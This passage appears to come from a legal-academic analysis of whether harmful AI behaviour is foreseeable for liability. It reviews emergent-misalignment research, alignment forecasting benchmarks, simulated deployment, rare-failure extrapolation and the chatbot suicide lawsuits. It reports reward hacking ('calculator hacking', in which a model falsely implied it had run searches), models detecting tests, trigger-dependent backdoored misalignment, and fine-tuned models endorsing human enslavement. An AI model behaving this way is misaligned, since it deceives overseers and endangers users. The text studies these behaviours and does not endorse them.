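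Reinforcement learning has its own scaling laws. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. It excludes roughly the first 1,500 hours of chip time, because including them made the fit unstable, and it measures performance on problems from the same collection used for training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) combines pretraining and reinforcement learning in one formula. The formula predicted results well for two model sizes left out of the fit, but the largest model measured had only 680 million parameters. With these methods, a developer can forecast how good a model will become at the tasks it is trained on, but they provide much less evidence about abilities it gains incidentally.

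### How well people have forecast AI progress

Developers sometimes point out that even experts were surprised, and forecasting results support this. In a contest that began in 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best score on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, would rise from 44% to 57.1%. It reached 67.5%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI experts in a 2022 tournament gave a 25% probability to the MMLU result that models later achieved, while superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave it 7.2%.

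Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people, most with some experience in AI, with the best scores at the end of the year.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
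| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |

Forecasters underestimated progress most in cybersecurity. The best score was 35% when they answered the survey, and the median forecaster expected it to nearly double within a year. A developer could use this survey to show that hacking ability grew faster than expected, but not that the growth itself was unexpected.

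Forecasters did worst in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a success by the end of 2027 at 7%.

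People who knew about this bias still found it hard to correct. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, with a 50% success rate. She had raised this estimate above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from 5, though the measurement was very uncertain (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A few forecasts overestimated progress. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

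By 2026, it was common knowledge that experts had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. An observer who knew this would have allowed for faster progress than the median expert expected, so a developer cannot rely on the median forecast as the limit of what was foreseeable.

### "When" and "whether"

Most of these mistakes were about dates. The researchers who answered 2054 thought AI would probably solve a major open problem eventually, but were wrong by decades about when. Developers who call emergent capabilities unpredictable often wrongly conclude that, because no one can say when a capability will appear, no one can say whether it will.

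Suppose an observer is 95% sure that a hacking ability will appear between 10²³ and 10²⁵ training operations, and thinks each tenfold increase in that range is equally likely to produce it. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations then has about a 48% chance of having the ability, and one trained with 10²⁵ has a 95% chance. The observer knows that the larger run doubles the chance of the ability without knowing at what scale it will appear.

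Sometimes it is uncertain whether a capability will appear at all. Performance on a few tasks gets worse with scale, and a model of any size may learn the wrong one of two rules. The forecasts so far also concern abilities that people had already named and could measure. Without a test there are no scores to extrapolate, so a claimant injured by a wholly unfamiliar ability would have to rely on a broader category of ability that people were already measuring. The robbed firm does not face this problem, because cybersecurity tests existed well before the model did.

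## Could the behaviour have been predicted from training data and trial use?

Scaling laws and test scores help to forecast what a model will be able to do, but are much less useful for forecasting what it will tend to do. The user who lost his savings by following a model's malicious advice is complaining about a tendency, so he has to show that fine-tuning on code with hidden security holes made such advice appreciably more likely. The probabilities in that example were invented, but the effect is real, and researchers have measured it and tried to forecast it since 2025.

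### The discovery of emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave hostile and dangerous answers on unrelated subjects after they fine-tuned it on insecure code. In each training example, a novice asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, co-author Evans (2025) describes how the model then answered neutral questions. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. It also expressed admiration for the Nazis and recommended dangerous actions without any warning, though at other times it answered normally.

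In comparison models, fine-tuning on secure code produced no such answers, and fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost none if the user in the examples had asked for the flaws and given a reason. The security holes alone were therefore not enough, and the concealment seems to have mattered. Evans tentatively suggests that because a malicious assistant would be more likely to write such code, each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious, and nothing in the data counteracts this.

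How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions it was asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, since picking questions after seeing the answers inflates the rate. Neither figure measures how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because people rarely ask a coding assistant questions such as what it thinks of humanity.

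*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes the discovery of emergent misalignment as an accident. In *finding emergent misalignment*, Betley attributes the discovery to luck, since it took several separate steps and any of them could easily not have happened. He adds that most people agree the result is very surprising. Surprise reported afterwards is weaker evidence than a forecast written down beforehand, but people usually overestimate how predictable a known result was, so the reaction suggests that few experts would have expected it.

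A developer that fine-tuned a model on such code in 2024 therefore had little reason to expect the model to give malicious financial advice, but by 2026 a developer doing the same could have consulted a good deal of published research.

### When the tendency appears

That research shows that the effect is easy to produce in some models and hard in others. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of each of 12 open models, from four families, on insecure code and another on secure code. They then gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences to complete. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

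Only two of the 12 models became clearly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Three more did so in only one run. The two models that did so in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models generally showed a stronger effect.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear link with size in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). A 14-billion-parameter model had the highest average, 0.565, and a 27-billion-parameter model had the lowest, 0.001. But their largest model had only 70 billion parameters, so the two studies don't contradict each other about very large models. The near-zero score may also be due to the fine-tuning method, which changed fewer parts of that model than of the others.

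Schreiber and Goldstein also examined checkpoints from the seven training runs in which misalignment appeared. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs, stopping at that checkpoint would have avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. That checkpoint did not always come late in training. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 of 40.

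Evans had reported that the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models was visible very early. His team's results may differ from Schreiber and Goldstein's because the two teams studied different models and used different methods. Evans's team tracked the probability of misaligned answers, which can reveal a tiny rise, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a statistically significant difference between sampled answers.

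A claimant can point to early stopping as a specific precaution, at least when the model was fine-tuned on code. It worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and no checkpoint achieved 90% of the medical task while behaving normally elsewhere. Their test included questions about safety and harm, so it partly measured what the training had taught directly. A developer who trains on such data has a stronger warning than one who trains on insecure code, and fewer ways to use the data safely.

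Data that looks harmless can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026), a paper that criticises the evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning models on unusual but innocent preferences. 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Another group had found 4.0% after training on deliberately flawed code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the most upvoted ones also caused some.

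Small details of the data can also change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the experimenters later traced most of the cure to a difference in answer length. Reading a dataset for obviously bad content is therefore not enough to predict what a model will learn from it.

### Forecasts from the training data

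Evans ended his talk by asking whether anyone could predict such behaviours instead of finding them by accident. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AlignmentForecastBench to test this. A forecaster receives a description of a model, a fine-tuning dataset and the name of a failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and gives the probability that the failure will emerge. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, which combine 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

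To settle the answers, the team fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure. Each question has four options, one of them bad, and the model answers it 20 times. The failure counts as "emerged" if the share of bad answers rises in a way that meets two conditions:

1. The rise is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time.
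2. The rise is larger than harmless fine-tuning would normally cause in the same model.

For the second condition, the team fine-tuned each model on six harmless datasets, on subjects such as astronomy and geography, and calculated a threshold:

τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ is the average change after harmless training, σ is the spread of those changes, and K is a multiplier. The team chose K for each model so that harmless datasets would cross the threshold no more than about 5% of the time. Suppose harmless training raises the share of sycophantic answers by 1 percentage point on average, with a spread of 0.5, and K is 2. The threshold is then 2 points. A rise from 10% to 11.5% doesn't count, even if it is statistically significant, but a rise from 10% to 14% does.

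This is close to the comparison in the adequacy test, and it sets a definite threshold for what is appreciable. The threshold favours claimants, though, because it is almost zero for some models, which hardly change under harmless training. Excluding the harmless datasets, about 15% of the cases that counted as emerged involved a rise of less than 1 percentage point. A behaviour that counts as emerged is therefore detectable, but it can be far from serious.

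The team tested forecasters on the five most capable models, using datasets that the forecasters had not been trained on. The failure occurred in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%. This rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong, because the team had deliberately filled many of the benchmark's datasets with bad examples.

AUROC, one of two scores used to judge the forecasts, measures ranking. If each case in which the failure emerged is paired with each case in which it didn't, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the first case a higher probability. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A forecaster can rank perfectly with badly wrong probabilities, for example by giving 2% to every failure that emerges and 1% to every failure that doesn't.

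That mistake shows up in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure that emerged as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the failure emerges and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it doesn't. Someone who knew only the base rate and always answered 22% would score about 0.173.

The most advanced general models did badly when the team simply asked them for a forecast, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. On a version of the test in which half the failures emerged, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as chance. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance.

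Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that combines four signals in a simple statistical formula:

- how often this kind of failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data pushes a model towards this failure, in the judgment of an AI auditor that reads a sample of it
- the auditor's highest such score for any of the failures
- how often the model already chose the bad answers before fine-tuning

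It reached an AUROC of 0.801, meaning it ranked about four in five pairs correctly. Its Brier score was 0.134, about 23% lower than the score for always predicting 22%. Given the same four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well (AUROC 0.785), but its probabilities were much less accurate (Brier score 0.206).

The formula relies mostly on the third signal, which means that data that pushes a model strongly towards any one kind of misbehaviour tends to cause other kinds too.

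A multiple-choice answer is only a stand-in for what a model does in conversation. The team used the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from an ordinary collection of chats, and models trained on the remaining chats mostly did better on the multiple-choice questions. But in long, open-ended conversations with an automated auditor, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Each dataset had only about 1,000 examples, and the experiments covered only fine-tuning on example answers. They provide no evidence about reinforcement learning, which is how the accounting firm's agent learned to make pointless look-ups.

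### Simulated deployment

Once a model exists, a developer can observe how it behaves in tests, but models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but gave only 5.4% of real conversations that label.

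In a study published in July 2026, a team at OpenAI tried to predict a new model's behaviour from its predecessor's conversations. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next response. An automated grader counted instances of 20 known kinds of misbehaviour in these responses, and a separate audit searched for new kinds. After the release, the team checked the forecasts by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series.

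The simulation was good at predicting whether a known problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of one type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. The gap was much narrower when smaller changes were included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%).

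The simulation was less good at predicting how often each problem would occur. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that the rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It did better than that assumption mainly where the rate changed. The following figures are rates per 100,000 responses.

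| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have exposed the behaviour before release. They treat this as limited evidence that the audit would catch other problems, because they ran it after release, when they already knew about the behaviour, and because the behaviour was fairly common. The result does show that the behaviour could be found in responses to ordinary users without anyone having to think of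 it first.

For GPT-5.4, the team knew about calculator hacking and had a grader for it, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast (352 instances per million responses instead of 17). Assuming no change in the rate would have been more accurate. The team attributes most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, probably because the two generated responses in different ways, a fault it has since corrected. It estimates that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Nobody knew this when the team made the forecast, so a developer using this method in early 2026 would have badly underestimated a known problem.

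The simulation also replaces only one response at a time. The user's earlier messages were replies to the old model, so the method may miss a companion chatbot that gradually draws someone in. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve results in early trials, but these covered general ChatGPT use, not months of conversation with one vulnerable person.

Agents' behaviour is even harder to predict, because testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team instead had another model imitate the replies of tools such as file systems and websites. When the imitating model had access to the original records and code, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. These trials used coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The developer of the accounting firm's agent could similarly test it on an imitation company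 registry and count the repeated requests.

The greatest practical limit is access to recent private conversations, which only the developer has, and a company launching its first product has none. The team instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. With this data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. A claimant's expert could therefore make a rough estimate without the developer's help, if the model was still available to run.

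### Extrapolating rare failures

A test of 1 million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, but with enough users such a failure will happen regularly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate such risks from tests in which no failures have occurred.

A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a dangerous one on the thousandth. A query's elicitation probability is its chance of getting a bad answer. Researchers measure it by sending the same query many times, or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, but a few have a much larger one. As the number of different queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them rises in a fairly regular way.

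The regularity is easiest to see if each probability is written as a power of ten, 10⁻ᵏ. Whenever the number of queries grows tenfold, k shrinks by roughly the same proportion. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, so k is 3. The tenth riskiest, which represents the worst to expect among 100 queries, has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so k is 4. The tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced k to three quarters of its value. Repeating that step gives the forecast:

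| Number of queries | k | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

A developer that sent each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures. Yet it should expect 100,000 queries to include at least one that, when sent, produces a bad answer about 2% of the time. If 100 people each send a query that risky, the chance that at least one of them gets a bad answer is 1 − 0.979¹⁰⁰, or about 88%. The real method fits a line through the ten highest probabilities instead of relying on two.

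Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. They also gave a model up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as those that turn a general model into a health or sales assistant, and asked whether it would seek power or resist being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the small test used for the forecast had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

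A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can still be better than the alternative, which is often to treat a clean test as proof of safety. An outside expert with access to the model can use the method without private traffic, but someone has to name the behaviour and write queries that resemble real ones. If users start asking for different things, the forecast no longer applies. The tests of tendencies used multiple-choice questions, and the largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions.

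### Types, rates and surprises

AlignmentForecastBench compares models with and without the training in question, as the adequacy test requires, but a simulated deployment only estimates how often one finished model misbehaves. To learn how much misbehaviour the careless reward for look-ups added, the developer would have to train a second model, perhaps a small one, with the better reward and run both models through the same simulated deployment.

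By 2026, developers could predict some general types of behaviour. Fine-tuning on answers that conceal harm can make a model misbehave broadly, and a carelessly designed reward can lead to reward hacking. Predicting the exact form is harder. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the eight questions from the original study. In 68% of the pairs, the models' scores for at least one of eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or discrimination, differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The user who lost his savings can therefore argue that the flawed code made some kind of harmful answer foreseeable, but he would struggle to show that anyone could have expected bad financial advice in particular.

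Developers can predict how often a behaviour will occur to within a factor of a few when the behaviour already has a name, the previous model shows it and it occurs often in ordinary chat. Even then, a forecast can be as wrong as the one for calculator hacking. The rate is much less certain for a newly fine-tuned model, because misalignment may appear in one training run and not in another on the same data.

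Nobody can yet reliably predict a behaviour that has no name and is too rare for an audit to notice. Williams and colleagues calculated that an audit of about 700,000 real conversations should catch any new behaviour that occurs more than once in roughly 35,000 responses, assuming the audit never overlooks a behaviour with at least ten examples. Behaviour that depends on a trigger can escape even a very large audit. Evans's team trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular signal appeared in the prompt, and its misalignment on other subjects was also visible only with that signal. Unexpected behaviour also remains common at companies with plenty of data. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that it had observed in its models over the previous six months.

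## Which knowledge counts against the developer

Before OpenAI published its six reports of unexpected behaviour, its staff probably knew things about its models that nobody outside the company knew. If one of those behaviours had already harmed a customer, a judge would have to decide whether to count what the staff knew, and perhaps also what they could have found out. Courts use at least four standards:

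- Actual knowledge is what this developer knew. A claimant who accuses a company of knowingly helping someone else do wrong usually has to prove it.
- The reasonable-developer standard adds what a careful developer would have found out. Courts use it in negligence cases.
- The state-of-science standard covers whatever the most advanced accessible research would have allowed someone to discover. It comes from European product liability law.
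- The optimal observer of the adequacy test can recognise anything that the methods of the time would have revealed. The judge then adds whatever else the developer knew.

For a model that sometimes gives malicious financial advice, the table gives a plausible answer to whether that tendency counts against the developer on the day of release.

| Situation on that day | Actual knowledge | Reasonable developer | State of science | Optimal observer |
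|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the company had seen the tendency in a trial | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A routine test would have shown it, but nobody ran one | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Only a method published a week earlier would have shown it | no | probably not | yes | yes |
| Only a rival's secret method would have shown it | no | no | probably not | arguable |
| No method would have shown it | no | no | no | no |

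For the adequacy test, the last column covers only the circumstances of the case, because the judge uses the general experience available at the date of the trial.

### What a company knows

Even actual knowledge is hard to establish in a large company. One engineer may have noticed security holes in the fine-tuning data, while a researcher on another team had read that such data can make a model malicious. Between them they knew enough to expect harm, but each had only part of the information.

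In a 1996 contract case about contaminated land, the BGH held that a company must organise itself so that staff record information likely to matter later, and look it up when it does. Otherwise a company would be better off than a single person because it divides its work. In 2016, the court refused to find an intention to cause harm by combining what different employees knew. A claimant can therefore rely more on what the engineer and the researcher knew when alleging carelessness than when alleging deliberate harm.

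AI companies also have records that no employee has read. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's automatic moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm. Under the reasoning of the 1996 case, a company that collects such flags for safety would struggle to defend itself by saying that nobody looked at them. It could better argue that a service with hundreds of millions of users produces more flags than staff can read, but that argument has limited force because a program could count the flags for each user.

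### The development-risk defence

European manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they took every care. Since 1985, however, they have been able to escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

The British version of the rule gave a producer a defence unless "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission thought this turned strict liability back into negligence and took the United Kingdom to court. In Commission v United Kingdom (C-300/95, decided in 1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint, because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had applied the rule wrongly. But the court also said that the knowledge relevant to the defence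 is the most advanced that exists, whatever the usual practice in the industry. The law presumes that the producer has this knowledge, so its ignorance is no excuse, provided the knowledge was accessible when the product went into circulation.

Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, explained accessibility by comparing two researchers. He said a manufacturer should know what an American academic publishes in an international English-language journal. It would be unrealistic to expect the manufacturer to know about a study by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that circulates only in that region. Tesauro also thought that a single expert's warning could make a risk foreseeable, even if most experts disagreed.

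Most published AI research is free to read online in English, so a developer could not plead that its engineers had overlooked one paper among thousands. It could plead ignorance of a rival's unpublished experiments, because it had no access to them. Awkwardly, this defence becomes stronger for other developers as leading companies withhold more of their worrying findings.

Article 11(1)(e) of the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps the defence. It refers to the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" and extends the relevant time to the period in which the manufacturer still controlled the product. If a developer hosts and updates its model, that period could last for years, so a discovery made long after release could defeat the defence.

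The defence also depends on what counts as discoverable. In January 2025, nobody had published that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model malicious, but anyone who had asked such a model a few dozen neutral questions might have noticed. A developer would say that nobody had any reason to ask. The claimant would reply that the directive requires only that someone could have discovered the defect, and its wording supports that reading.

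Patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions brought the English case A v National Blood Authority (2001). Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that a producer who knows of a risk and supplies the product anyway cannot rely on being unable to tell which items are bad. Similarly, a developer that knows its models sometimes invent facts could not defend itself by showing that it had no way to spot a particular false answer.

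### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from the unpredictability of their models, because they chose it. Engineers always leave some details of a design unspecified. Someone who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. Similarly, AI developers choose large neural networks over simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees, because the networks perform better. When they use reinforcement learning, they specify a reward but not how the model should obtain it. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and concludes that courts should relax the foreseeability requirement in favour of people injured by autonomous agents.

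He answers three objections. The first is that opacity is simply a property of complex systems, and he replies that developers chose the complexity. The second is that AI companies spend a lot on making models easier to interpret, which he regards as a late attempt to fix a problem they treated as less important than performance. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way, and he replies that courts have often found a whole industry's custom careless.

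His reply to the first objection is the weakest. No decision tree can hold a conversation or write software, so for a general-purpose model the real alternative was not to build it, and negligence law doesn't usually treat that as a precaution the developer should have taken. Treating the choice of a neural network as enough for attribution would also make the developer answerable for every harm the model causes, because that choice lies behind everything the model does.

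The argument works better for smaller choices. The developer of the accounting firm's agent could have built the same product while rewarding only useful look-ups. A company that chooses a method whose results it cannot specify also has more reason to test those results than a company that writes every rule itself. Abungu proposes only that courts accept as a general rule that agents can foreseeably injure people, which establishes a duty of care. Courts would still examine carelessness and proximate cause case by case. He limits the proposal to personal injury, so it would not help the accounting firm.

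### Who can look, and who has a reason to

According to Rane, ordinary people are bad at predicting AI models because they treat the models like other people. Humans can guess one another's intentions because they share a biology and much of their experience. A model shares neither, but its training makes it sound as though it does. Developers could find out what their models tend to do, given time and money, but she thinks they currently have the least incentive to look. She calls this the foreseeability paradox.

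Developers are best placed to observe how their models behave, because no outsider has the same access to recent conversations. Outsiders can still discover unexpected behaviour, as Betley and his co-authors did when they found emergent misalignment in OpenAI's model.

Whether a developer gains by not testing its model depends on the legal standard. Suppose a safety test costs £1 million and there is a 30% chance that the model has a dangerous tendency. Fixing it would cost £5 million, and releasing the model unfixed would cause £20 million of injuries. Testing and fixing any problem would then cost the developer £2.5 million on average. If courts counted only actual knowledge, skipping the test would cost it nothing. Under the reasonable-developer standard, skipping the test would cost £6 million on average, so testing would be cheaper. But if only a quarter of the victims could prove what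 the missing test would have shown, that figure would fall to £1.5 million, and skipping the test would again be cheaper.

Rane therefore objects to how hard it is to prove what a developer would have found, more than to the reasonable-developer standard itself. To address this, she proposes that courts start from presumptions unfavourable to developers, for example that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. A developer could rebut them by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, or by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of real uses. That would give even a developer that expects to find problems a reason to test, although small companies would find testing harder to afford.

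### Whether a general warning is enough

Some developers say openly that their models will surprise them. Rane treats this as knowledge, since developers, unlike their customers, know to expect unexpected behaviour. A developer who expects surprises and releases the model anyway has not necessarily accepted whatever happens.

A general warning, though, carries very little information. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models will go on to injure someone. If all 1,000 come with a warning that they may behave unexpectedly, the chance that any given model will injure someone is still 5%. Now suppose testers report that 40 of the 50 harmful models, and 60 of the other 950, flatter users more as conversations get longer. A model with such a report has a 40% chance of injuring someone. Unlike the general warning, the specific report gives a developer reason to treat that model differently from the rest.

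Counting general warnings as acceptance would also punish companies for being honest, because if two companies released equally dangerous models, the one that had given no warning would be better off.

The BGH did set wider limits in the inoculation case because the authorities had been willing to accept a remote risk. But that risk was of a known kind of harm, and the family's successful claim did not depend on fault. A developer that says only that surprises will happen has not identified any kind of harm it is willing to cause.

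Such a developer does have a reason to take precautions that work against many surprises, such as spending limits, a gradual release, and a way to stop the model quickly. The accounting firm could argue that a company that expected odd behaviour should have made its agent pause after the hundredth identical paid request, which it could have done without foreseeing the wasteful look-ups. A general warning can therefore support attribution for harms that a general precaution would have stopped. It gives much weaker support for attribution when a companion chatbot gradually draws in a lonely user, because no simple limit would catch that.

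Developers also use warnings as a defence. In Florida, for example, a user who knew the danger cannot win a claim for failure to warn. Courts should require the same level of detail whether a warning is used against the developer or in its defence. If "this model may make mistakes" is too vague to show that the developer foresaw a user's suicide, it is also too vague to have warned the user's family.

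### Foreseeability in the chatbot cases

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Federal judge Anne Conway ruled on foreseeability in May 2025, before any evidence had come in, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations about what the defendants knew were true. The defendants argued that they owed the boy no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway found no authority for comparing control over an app to a hospital's custody of a patient, but she relied on a Florida rule that anyone who creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" owes a duty to reduce it.

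This was the easier part of the question. Under the Florida precedent Conway applied, foreseeability comes up again under proximate cause, where the court looks at the particular injury as well as the general danger.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which required proof of actual knowledge, not just carelessness in not knowing. She alleged that the chatbots were built on Google's LaMDA model, and that Google employees had studied the model's dangers and described its defects in internal reports. Conway allowed the claim to proceed. Rane's worry is realistic here, because Google would have had a stronger defence to this claim if its employees had never studied those dangers.

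No court will decide whether Garcia's allegations were true unless the case reopens. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes an agreement "in principle" that covered several families' suits.

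The Raine case is still open. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including strict liability and negligence for both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings. OpenAI's November 2025 answer focuses on causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also blames his misuse of the product.

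The 100 referrals may show that OpenAI took some care, but they also make it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. OpenAI had evidently thought about suicidal users, since ChatGPT steered them towards help. The parties are therefore more likely to dispute whether ChatGPT contributed to the death and whether the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI relies more on foreseeability in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Conway asked a broader question in Garcia, which was whether the defendants had created a general risk. A judge who asked the same question here would give little weight to OpenAI's ignorance of one man's plans.

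Raine will not produce a quick answer, because the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combines it with similar suits in San Francisco. There were 12 cases in June 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By a hearing in July, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over suicide and other harm, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) thought the litigation could last for years. In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's liability as an open question.

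The later suits may be easier to win on foreseeability. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company could not seriously deny that it knew of the general danger if a user died after that date. Families suing over a death in April 2025 need older records to show that it knew.

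### Hindsight bias

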